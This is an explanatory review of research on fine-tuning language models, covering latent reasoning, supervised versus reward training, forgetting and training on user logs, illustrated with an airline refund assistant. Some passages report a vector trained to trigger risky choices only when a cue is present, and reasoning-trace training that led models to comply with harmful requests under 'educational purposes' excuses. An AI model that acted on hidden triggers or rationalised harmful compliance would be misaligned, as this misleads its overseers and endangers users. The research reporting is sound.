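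The study also found that fine-tuning a model worked about as well as giving the original model 2 to 16 attempts and having a perfect judge pick the correct one. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, and it gained little from the training. This fits well with the idea that fine-tuning brings out skills the models already had, since they improved most where they could already succeed occasionally.

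### Small changes that bring out reasoning

An adapter with a rank far below 64 can still produce much of this gain. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter on every layer of the same Qwen model, using 1,000 R1 traces. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model.

| Test | Original model | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
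|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The often-quoted figure of 73–90% is the share of full fine-tuning's improvement that the adapter achieved, not its share of the final score. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the three models solved 7, 15 and 18. Although the adapter is small, at 2 bits per parameter it could store most or all of the information in its 10 million training tokens. Its improvement on problems from separate tests is a better reason to doubt that it relied on stored answers.

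A rank-1 adapter is also very restricted in what it can do to any one matrix. Its two matrices shrink to two lists of numbers, a and b, and for an input x it adds

BAx = (a · x) b

The direction b is fixed, and only its strength, a · x, depends on the input. Ward and colleagues found that many of these strengths rose on recognisable material, such as the word "Wait" or mathematical symbols. The adapter had 448 pairs of a and b across the model, which together could do more than a single pair. Still, it would be surprising if so few directions created mathematical reasoning from nothing.

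Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to bring out reasoning without changing any weights. They sorted sentences from reasoning traces into kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the original model write that kind of sentence when added to its activations. They then had the original model generate text, using a reasoning model to select which vector to apply based on the text so far.

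When QwQ steered 12% of the tokens generated by Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 63.4% to 84.4%, closing 91% of the gap to QwQ's 86.4%. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform.

The method recovered less of the gap when the director was a model trained on R1's traces: 57% to 60% for the two larger models, 18% for a small Qwen model and only 3.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Imitating a stronger model's traces may therefore add more new skill than reinforcement learning does, at least in small models. Poorly trained steering vectors would also explain the low figures.

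Even in the best case, much of the gain depended little on when the vectors were applied. Venhoff and colleagues also trained one general vector on whole reasoning traces, which alone raised accuracy to 76.8%, closing 58% of the gap to QwQ. This vector seems to capture a fuller, more explanatory style. Adding the specific vectors at random moments gave 77.8%, and adding them at the right moments gave the full 84.4%. The reasoning model also had more influence than the paper's title suggests. At each steered position, the system tried several vector strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability, so some of that model's knowledge of how to continue could have affected the output.

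*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* also reports that about 8% of the words account for most of the gap between a small base model and a stronger reasoning model. Most of these words come early, where the model is choosing an approach.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues used the original model's activations to compute a steering vector for backtracking. The vector made the fine-tuned reasoning model backtrack but did not have this effect on the original model. Fine-tuning taught the model to backtrack using a direction it already represented, so the skill was only partly new.

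### What changed inside a reasoning model

The transcoder adapters in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) are a tool for studying a model after fine-tuning, not a way to fine-tune it. The researchers took a reasoning model and replaced its fine-tuned MLP layers with the original model's. Beside each layer, they trained a small network to make up the difference between the original layer and the fine-tuned one. Each network has thousands of features, but only a few are active at any token, so researchers can check what text activates each one.

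In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, an AI judge classed about 48% of the features as general language, 37% as technical content such as mathematics and code, and 9% as typical of reasoning models. The researchers traced hesitation, such as writing "Wait", to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these features reduced uses of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and cut the length of replies by more than half. Accuracy held steady on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, AIME 2025.

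In one example, the model correctly worked out that a sum was 70, then wrote "Wait". Hu and colleagues found that the number 70 did not meaningfully contribute to the model writing this word. They also found that none of the learned features was checking the answer, so if the model did check it, it did so outside those features. The training seems to have added a reflex that depends mostly on the original model's computation.

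This supports the view that fine-tuning brings out an existing ability to hesitate, but it leaves much of the gain in accuracy unexplained. When the researchers added groups of features to a stripped-down version of the model, those typical of reasoning raised average accuracy by 3.1 points and made replies 2,729 tokens longer. The general-language and technical features added 2.0 and 1.3 points, with only 898 and 283 more tokens respectively. So part of the improvement came from changes with no obvious link to planning or checking. The method can't distinguish new computations from small adjustments to old ones, and it doesn't explain changes in the attention layers. None of these studies of reasoning used conversation logs.

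### One push for every input

Some adapters add almost the same vector whatever the input, which is even simpler than the rank-1 formula allows. Wang and colleagues found this in their hidden-function experiments and on other tasks. In one, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose either the safe or the risky option in invented situations, without labelling which was which. In another, they gave the model distances and directions to a city with a code name, and it had to identify the city.

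The researchers compared what a rank-64 adapter on a single layer added at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these additions lay along the same line. For the model trained to be cautious, the words closest to this direction included "lowering" and "cautious". The researchers then trained a single vector in place of the adapter. It did as well as or better than the adapter on the risk, city and function tasks.

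Adding the same vector to a model's activations on every input can still produce different behaviour on different inputs. When training examples called for risky choices only if the prompt contained a trigger, training a single vector was enough to produce this behaviour, including on new examples of the same kind. The vector probably changed the attention queries at the last token so that they responded to the trigger only when it was present.

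If one vector can replace an adapter, the adapter has almost certainly not learned a new multi-step procedure, because a vector cannot hold a list of steps and the conditions for each. It can only shift a model towards something the rest of the network already does. The airline could test for this with fairly little compute by training a single vector on the refund chats and comparing it with the adapter on new fares. If they do equally well, the adapter was probably bringing out an ability the model already had. If the adapter does much better, it has learned something that depends more on the input, though that could be either a procedure or a list of amounts.

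### Training on another model's replies

Fine-tuning can also hide an ability. In 2026, researchers trained models with low-rank adapters on other models' answers to general chat prompts, and tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores for following instructions and for multiple-choice questions mostly held up, but some models became much worse at mathematics that needed long reasoning. Removing the few mathematical prompts from the training data made no difference. A weak teacher wasn't the whole explanation, because training on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also harmed Qwen models.

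To test whether the model had lost the ability, the researchers trained it on an equal mix of two kinds of example. The first kind had a label for mode A in the prompt and the model's own replies. The second had a label for mode B and the other model's replies. After training, the model was worse at mathematics in mode B but not in mode A. General damage to the weights should have made it worse in both modes.

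The researchers tentatively suggest that a model learns to reason in its own style of laying out a problem, and reasons badly when fine-tuning makes it adopt a different one. Consistent with this, a little training on the model's own earlier chat replies usually restored its ability at mathematics, although those replies were unrelated to the test problems. Starting its answer with a few of its old words also helped. Training on lists of three-digit numbers written by the other model did much less harm, presumably because numbers carry little style.

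Two results fit this explanation less well. With up to 64 attempts per problem, the gap between a damaged model and the original narrowed but didn't close. Under full fine-tuning, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got worse in both modes and recovered only partly, while the Qwen models behaved much as they had with adapters.

Li and colleagues had seen something similar in 2025. When they trained their Qwen model on short worked solutions to mathematics problems, its score on MATH500 fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. The solutions were no doubt mostly correct, but training on them made the model work through problems more tersely than it normally did.

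Replies by airline staff, or by an older chatbot from another supplier, could have the same effect. If the assistant gets refunds wrong more often after fine-tuning, the airline should check whether it gets them right when it starts a reply in its old style. If so, it can still do the subtraction, and a little training on its own replies may fix the problem.

### Does fine-tuning only select?

The results on elicitation have led some people to a much stronger conclusion, that fine-tuning never teaches a procedure. The argument goes roughly like this:

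1. The original model can already carry out every step that the fine-tuned model uses.
2. Fine-tuning changes only which steps the model takes, and when.
3. Selecting and ordering steps that a model can already carry out is not learning a procedure.
4. Therefore, fine-tuning teaches no procedures.

*Continually self-improving AI* says that no amount of later training can elicit an ability that pretraining never supplied, and that pretraining therefore sets the ceiling on performance. The first claim is true by definition, because eliciting an ability means bringing out one that already exists. The second doesn't follow, since later training might also add abilities.

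Whether **Premise 1** holds depends on how large a step is. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model solved some problems up to 67.2% of the time, although the original model never solved them, however many attempts the researchers gave it. The paper presents this as proof of fundamentally stronger abilities. If a step means a whole solution, the result is strong evidence against the premise.

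The original model's failure on every attempt is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning added a skill if the solution consists of smaller steps. Suppose a solution requires ten good decisions in a row and the original model makes each with probability 0.3. It will solve the problem with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about once in 170,000 attempts, so even 1,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If fine-tuning raises each probability to 0.96, the model solves the problem 66% of the time, although the original model could already make each of the ten decisions some of the time.

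Sheikh's model, which learned to multiply in base 7, raises the same difficulty. It lacked the skill before training, but it could probably already multiply small numbers and carry digits. One can always divide a procedure into steps small enough for the original model, down to single words. Doing so makes premise 1 safe but requires giving up premise 3, since nobody would say a model can already do everything it has the words for.

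**Premise 2** is false as a general claim, because fine-tuning can also add facts. Adapters have stored random codes and invented phone numbers that no model could have known beforehand. Elicitation still plays a part in learning facts. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to match medical terms with their identifiers, and found that they learned a pair fastest if the original model already had some trace of it, too weak to produce reliably. But the original model may have no trace of the airline's €60 fee, which the refund procedure needs. The backtracking vector also counts against the premise, because the original model had the direction but didn't respond to it in the same way.

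Premise 3 is the least plausible. Someone who knows the times tables and can add still has to learn long multiplication, which consists entirely of choosing and ordering those operations. A model that learns such an ordering has learned a procedure, because it can apply the ordering to new cases. Li and colleagues' shuffled traces show how much the order can matter, since they kept every individual step.

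If the original model follows the whole procedure after one sentence of instruction, saying that fine-tuning taught the procedure is misleading. If it calculates refunds on new fares correctly once the refund rule is in its instructions, the model could already do the arithmetic, and fine-tuning supplied the rule and the habit of applying it.

The argument therefore fails, but a weaker claim still holds. When a strong model trains on a few thousand reasoning traces or fewer, much of its improvement in mathematics comes from using abilities it already had.

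### Measuring how much the training supplied

Accuracy before and after fine-tuning can't separate the two cases, because a hidden ability and a missing one can both start with a score of zero. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting how much useful information the model absorbs on the way:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i just before the model first trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. EDL, the excess description length, is the total amount by which the losses ℓᵢ exceed L.

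Suppose the assistant's loss on the correct refund is 3 bits at first and 0.2 bits after training on 1,000 chats. If the loss falls steadily to its final level over the first 20 chats, EDL is about 20 × 2.8 / 2 = 28 bits. If it takes 800 chats, EDL is about 1,120 bits. The final accuracy could be the same in both cases, but in the first the training added very little information, which suggests it brought out a skill the model already had. Memorised answers don't count towards EDL unless they help on new examples, so a model that memorises random labels scores close to zero.

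A low figure does not prove that the model had the skill before fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues point out that even a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule. A model that can already subtract needs only a few bits to learn that the fee is €60. Learning the format of the replies also adds some bits at the start, whether or not the model learns anything else. The paper develops the idea with mathematics and toy models, so it gives no threshold that the airline could use.

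Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead measure the shortest program that gets a model to a chosen score:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

The program can contain a prompt, an adapter or a set of training examples in compressed form. Nobody can calculate the true minimum length, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from a pretrained model. Reaching the model's best performance could take megabytes or gigabytes, but after its developers had trained it further, a far shorter program gave the same result. On this view, later training matters a lot even when the ability was there from the start, because it makes the ability much easier to reach.

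A short program can still contain something new to the model. "Subtract €60 from the fare." is 27 characters long, or a little over 200 bits, but no pretrained model could have inferred that rule alone. The rule can be stated so briefly because the model can already interpret "subtract" and "fare".

### Why rank 1 can be enough for mathematics

A rank-1 adapter recovers most of the gain in reasoning, which seems to conflict with the failure of larger adapters to learn customer-service flowcharts. Limited capacity does not explain that failure. The travel flowchart has 14 steps and 3 decision points, so if each decision has two outcomes, it has about 17 arrows. Specifying which of the 14 steps an arrow leads to takes log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits, or about 65 bits for all the arrows. The conditions for each decision would add to this, but even a rank-1 adapter can store millions of bits.

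A likelier explanation is that the adapter had different things to learn in the two tasks. In both, the original model could already carry out the individual steps. The small travel model, for example, did fairly well when software gave it an instruction at each turn. In mathematics, the original model could also roughly predict which step should come next, because pretraining text is full of worked solutions and checking a result makes sense in almost any problem. An adapter could help just by making such steps more likely. General habits like these don't determine that this travel agency asks for a budget before it presents options, so the model has to learn each transition from the dialogues and work out from the conversation which step it has reached.

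The training data differed as well, since reasoning traces spell out the intermediate steps and the service dialogues left the flowchart hidden.

The scoring was also stricter for the service agents. On a mathematics test, only the final number counts, so a model can make a mistake, correct it and still get full marks, whereas an agent that books the wrong trip has failed the customer even if it then reconsiders.

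Style may have made the results worse. The service adapters for Qwen models were trained on dialogues written by Claude. Such training can leave a model reasoning in an unfamiliar way, and the models' replies did become less natural. But style can't fully explain the results, because full fine-tuning on the same dialogues worked well.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If the hidden flowchart was the obstacle, naming the steps in the training dialogues should help. If style was the obstacle, having the Qwen model rewrite Claude's replies in its own words before training should help, even without naming any steps. If neither change helps, the case for a limit on what low-rank adapters can learn becomes much stronger.

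## Whether imitation memorises and reward training generalises

Most of the models described so far learned by imitating recorded replies. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that such training makes models memorise, whereas training by reward teaches them rules they can apply to new cases. The claim became widely known, and several later papers dispute it.

### A card game with two rules

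Chu and colleagues tested the claim with a card game. The model gets four cards and has to make 24 from their values by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contains at least one of these cards. Each prompt includes the rule that applies, so the model has all the information it needs.

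Take an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. Under the training rule, one solution is

10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24

Under the test rule the king is 13, and a solution is

(13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24

A model that still counts the king as 10 will give the old solution, which now uses a number that isn't in the hand. A model that reuses the old solution's pattern with 13 gets 13 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 33. To win, the model has to search for a new combination. A model can also follow the new rule and still lose, as in one sample exchange where it correctly reads the king as 13 but answers (1 + 6) × 3 + 13, which is 34.

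The researchers also used a navigation task, in which the model follows directions through a city. In training it turned by compass point ("north", "southwest"), and in the test it had to say "left" or "slightly right". Both tasks had text and picture versions. The researchers first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised fine-tuning on the task, then continued with either more supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, changing all the weights. They used no adapters or user logs.

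| Task | Change in the test | Starting model | More supervised training | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, pictures | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | Left and right replace compass points | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, pictures | Left and right replace compass points | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
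| Cards, pictures | Red suits replace black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, pictures | Routes from cities around the world | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

More supervised training lowered the score on every changed test, and reward training raised it, though some of the gains were small. The reward-trained model still failed 85% of the text hands under the new rule, so "generalises" overstates the result. The last row covers only 18 routes, so the percentages correspond to 3, 2 and 14 successes.

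Reward training also gave the model practice at retrying. A program checked each answer and the model could try again, as it could in the test, whereas the supervised examples contained only correct first answers. When reward training allowed ten attempts per hand, the score under the new card rule rose by six points, but with one attempt it rose by only about half a point. Supervised training on records that included mistakes and the checker's messages still made the model worse under the new rule, so practice at retrying doesn't explain the whole difference.

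Reward training had limits too. Without supervised training first, every run on the card game failed, because the original model rambled and the scoring program couldn't find an answer. Reward training also could not correct a model that had already overfitted to the navigation rule.

### Able to play but ignoring the instruction

A model that fails under a new rule may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but ignore the instruction. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, distinguished these explanations. They repeated the card game with a Qwen and a Llama model, and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In training, the Sokoban commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the test, the prompt renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4.

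Early in supervised training, the models mostly used the new command names when the prompt told them to, but later they went back to the old ones. To find out whether they could still solve the puzzles, the researchers built a fake test that gave the new instruction but scored replies by the old one. The Qwen model scored 93% on the fake test, close to its 98% on the familiar task, but zero on the real test with renamed commands. It could still play Sokoban, but it ignored a part of the prompt that had never varied in training.

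The researchers then varied the instructions during training, using random words for the Sokoban commands and several sets of values for the face cards. They also trained on reasoning traces instead of bare answers. The table shows the card game results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Face cards count as 10 | As 5 | As 11, 12, 13 | Five cards in a hand | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
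| Answers, one instruction | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 68% |
| Answers, varied instructions | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Traces, one instruction | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% | 0% |
| Traces, varied instructions | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% | 0% |
| Reward training | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% | 0% |

Varied instructions helped a lot when face cards counted as 5. On Chu and colleagues' own test, where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, varied instructions raised the score only from 0% to 6%. That test requires sums with larger numbers than the model had practised, and the model did much better only with reasoning traces. The unvarying instruction therefore explains the Sokoban failure well, but it was only one of two obstacles in the original card game.

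The comparison with reward training somewhat favours the supervised models, because they imitated traces from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained by reward on the same tasks. For every method, the researchers also reported the checkpoint with the best average over the tests, including the changed ones. A company can't choose a checkpoint this way for cases it hasn't seen yet. Even so, the results refute the idea that the supervised loss forces a model to memorise.

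### Training length, data quality and model strength

Ren, Wang and colleagues reported in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026) that stopping training too early can also give a misleading result. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces, keeping only traces with correct answers. After one pass through the data, the model's mathematics scores had risen a lot, but its coding and science scores had risen little and its instruction-following scores had fallen. Over eight passes, most of these scores dipped and then rose above the original model's. The replies became very long during the dip and shortened again as the scores recovered.

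Repetition helped here, unlike in Sheikh's experiment with base-7 multiplication. With the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000 examples.

The kind of data mattered at least as much. The table gives scores for the 14-billion-parameter model after the full training.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Coding | Hard science questions | Instruction following |
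|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same problems, final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Number game with long traces | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

In the number game, Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, much as in the card game. Its traces contain almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, so stored answers can hardly explain the gain on competition problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned habits such as checking and backtracking. As with the other results on reasoning traces, it may already have had those habits and learned to use them more. The weakest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test after training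 on the mathematics traces. The researchers suggest that it copied the length of the traces without learning to reason better.

Training on the same traces made the models comply with more harmful requests, and they often justified doing so in their reasoning, for instance by claiming that the answer was "for educational purposes". Such excuses appeared in 67.3% of replies after training with traces, compared with 31.0% after training on the final solutions alone and 6.3% for the original model. The training problems contained nothing harmful. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. If so, a learned procedure can carry over to situations where it is unwanted.

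They also compared supervised and reward training on the same problems with the same number of updates. Supervised training did better on all five reasoning tests, and results elsewhere were mixed. But the supervised examples came from a 32-billion-parameter model, while the reward-trained model learned only from its own attempts.

### Giving both methods the same amount of data

Reward training usually produces several attempts at each problem, whereas a supervised dataset often has one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied how much of the difference in generalisation this explains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve kinds of reasoning outside mathematics. Reward training raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

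Supervised training with one correct solution per problem did worse than that. Solutions from a copy of the model that had already gone through reward training worked better than solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a mix of 70% from the reward-trained copy and 30% from Qwen3-14B worked better than either alone.

The researchers then increased the number of solutions. Reward training had produced about 39,000 correct attempts, and a supervised dataset of that size almost closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 wrong attempts, to match the total number from reward training, closed it. At this larger size, a mixture with 90% of its solutions from the reward-trained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B did better than reward training. Wrong attempts may help because many of their steps are right, as in Li and colleagues' experiment with wrong final answers.

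To explain the effect of dataset size, Hou and colleagues had an AI model label the method used in each solution. It identified 138 methods, a few very common and most rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used rare methods more often on other subjects, and did so successfully. The researchers also proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that supervised training generalises to methods that are common enough in the data but can fail on rare ones, while reward training learns all the correct methods about equally.

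Some of the measured differences probably reflect answer format. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, the reward-trained model 45.7%, and the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the last model must often have answered in a form the scoring program couldn't use. The best supervised datasets also came mostly from a reward-trained model. The study therefore shows that imitation can pass on what a model learned through reward training, but it doesn't show that a company could skip reward training.

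Reward training still outperforms supervised training in many direct comparisons. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found it consistently better for legal translation and cites similar results for classifying documents and answering medical questions. The two methods also work well in sequence. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, some newer ways of combining them seemed to outperform supervised training followed by reward training only because of bugs in the training software. The survey also reports evidence that reward training works better from an early supervised checkpoint, which fits with Chu and colleagues' finding that it failed to rescue an overfitted checkpoint.

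### Why a model's own replies change it less

The leading explanation for the difference concerns who wrote the replies. In reward training the model learns from its own replies, which it already considers fairly probable. In supervised training it may have to imitate replies it would almost never have written. A standard measure of how far this moves the model is the KL divergence:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ p_new(y) log [p_new(y) / p_old(y)]

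The sum runs over all possible replies y to a prompt. Suppose the airline's assistant gives the right refund in its usual wording 40% of the time and in the staff's clipped wording 1% of the time, and is wrong the other 59%. If reward training removes the wrong replies and keeps the proportions of the right ones, the usual wording rises to about 98% and the staff's wording to about 2%, a divergence of log(1/0.41) ≈ 0.9 nats. If supervised training makes the assistant always give the right refund in the staff's wording, the divergence is log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 nats. Supervised training therefore changes the assistant much more in this example, although both methods make it always right.

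Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proved for a simplified case that reward training finds the solution that diverges least from the original model. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. The model could learn the new task by either method, but its performance on unrelated tests fell much more after supervised training.

In a small network that classified images of digits, the divergence on the new task, calculated with the old and new models swapped in the formula, predicted almost all of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes this figure, but R² was 0.71 for the language models. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well in the small network, so a small adapter doesn't necessarily protect old abilities.

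Two further experiments suggest that the replies used for training matter more than the training method. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training on the outputs of a reward-trained model, the resulting model forgot no more than one trained with rewards. In the digit task, they also calculated the correct labels closest to the original network's behaviour, and a network given supervised training on those labels forgot even less.

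Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with larger models. On Countdown, supervised training on a 70-billion-parameter model's replies raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 25.5 points and lowered its average on other tests by 36.4. Reward training raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points with no loss elsewhere. Supervised training on correct replies that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the researchers had the model write new replies at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, they found that the divergence did not always predict forgetting.

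Forgetting an old ability is different from memorising answers, but it could explain part of the card game result. The models could follow new instructions before supervised training, and Lin and colleagues saw them lose that ability during it. They also added a penalty that kept the model close to the original. This helped, but less than varying the instructions did, so how far a model moves from the original is probably only part of the explanation.

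### Better scores from random rewards

Reward training can also raise a score through memorised answers. Other researchers had found that Qwen2.5 models improved on public mathematics tests even when the rewards were random. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models had seen the tests in pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test published after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

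The researchers then randomly generated long arithmetic problems, which could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model's performance on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

Random rewards can have an effect because of a safety limit in the training method. Once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its previous value, the limit blocks updates that would move it further but allows updates that would move it back. For a token at 0.5, the downward correction above the upper limit of 0.6 roughly cancels the upward correction below the lower limit of 0.4. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the upward correction remains, so training makes already likely outputs more likely, and on a contaminated test the likely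 output is often the memorised answer.

This mechanism would also strengthen answers a model is sure of because it can work them out. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from format, since the Qwen model started with a much higher score without its chat template. The completed problems are strong evidence that the test had leaked, but they don't show how much of the gain came from recall.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of a Qwen model trained with such rewards. On MATH-500, the answers became easier for the model to predict, while the full text of problem and answer became harder. In Llama and OLMo models, both became harder. The researchers traced the Qwen effect mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling certain neurons there. However, they treated every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked,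 which assumes part of what they wanted to show. On the newer, uncontaminated test, the model improved slightly on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The researchers attributed this to better formatting and abilities the model already had.

### What this implies for a log

None of these experiments used production logs, but logs often have the features that made supervised training do badly, such as instructions that hardly vary. If every chat from the past year begins with the same note about a €60 fee, the assistant can lower its loss without using the note, and may ignore it when the fee changes. The airline could make copies of its refund chats with other fees and recalculate the amounts. The refund on a €431 fare would be €386 with a €45 fee and €351 with an €80 fee. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that training on these copies would teach the assistant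 to apply the stated fee, though not necessarily to handle harder calculations.

The replies in a log usually come from staff, an older model or another company's model, so imitating them may move the assistant far from its usual behaviour. The airline could instead take only the customers' questions from the log and have the current assistant answer each one several times. A program would keep the replies whose amounts match the booking, and the assistant would train on those. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the assistant should write new replies before each training pass. This method works only if the assistant is sometimes right already and a program can check the answer. A complaint about a rude steward has no amount to check, so the airline would have to rely on methods that learn from user feedback.

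Training on several replies to each question would also expose the assistant to more ways of handling it. A log normally has only one reply per question, and most replies follow the usual method. If staff occasionally split a refund between a card and a voucher, the log may contain too few examples for the assistant to learn that method.

Reward training on the logged questions would not rule out memorised answers either. An assistant that has memorised the refunds for popular fares can earn most of the reward, because the program checks only the amount. The airline could reduce this problem by training the assistant on randomly generated fares and fees, much as Wu and colleagues did with arithmetic, and holding some back for the test.

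## What models have learned from real users' conversations

Suppose a passenger who cancelled a €431 ticket nine days before departure asks the airline's assistant how much she will get back, and it answers "€180". She objects that the cancellation fee is only €60. The assistant apologises and says "€371". The airline can train on this exchange in at least four ways, and they teach the model different things.

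### One correction, four training signals

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every reply in the log. It makes "€180" more likely as the answer to the passenger's first question, because her complaint doesn't affect the loss. It also makes "€371" more likely, but only after a customer has complained.

Rewriting moves the correction to the first reply. A model uses the complaint to turn "€180" into "€371", and preference training then favours the new answer over the old one. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which lowers this loss:

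loss = −log σ(β [log(p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the question, y⁺ is the rewritten reply and y⁻ is the original one. The model in training gives the probabilities p, and a frozen copy from before training gives p₀. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall while both replies become less likely, as long as the probability of "€180" falls faster.

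A rating carries less information. If the passenger clicks thumbs down, reinforcement learning makes "€180" less likely without indicating the right amount. Companies often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people prefer, then use it to score new replies. If passengers tend to like large refunds, the reward model may score "€431" above "€371".

The fourth method comes from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. It compares the probability that the model gives to each token of its reply with and without the user's next message, o, in the prompt:

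Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

If the model gives "180" a probability of 0.5 before reading the complaint and 0.02 after it, A is about −3.2, and training makes "180" less likely. The complaint hardly changes the probability of "Your refund is", so training has little effect on those words. The full method compares the probabilities of every possible token at each position, so it also raises the probability of "371" if the complaint made that more likely. The experiments use an estimate that needs less compute because it is based on one token per position. When a user changes the subject, the model learns almost nothing. In one example, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks what 27 × 4 is, and A stays near zero throughout the email.

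Rewriting and the before-and-after comparison both rely on the customer being right. If the passenger wrongly insists that cancellation is free, both methods may push the model towards "€431". Even when the complaint is correct, the model may learn to subtract the €60 fee, which helps with every fare, or only that the answer for a €431 ticket is "€371".

### How much the complaint adds

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, tested rewriting and reward models on WildChat conversations. GPT-4o classed about 27% of the users' messages as new attempts at a request with feedback, such as a correction or clarification, and only 1% as praise. To avoid training on ChatGPT's words, the researchers kept the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write new assistant replies, so some complaints may not fit the replies they now follow.

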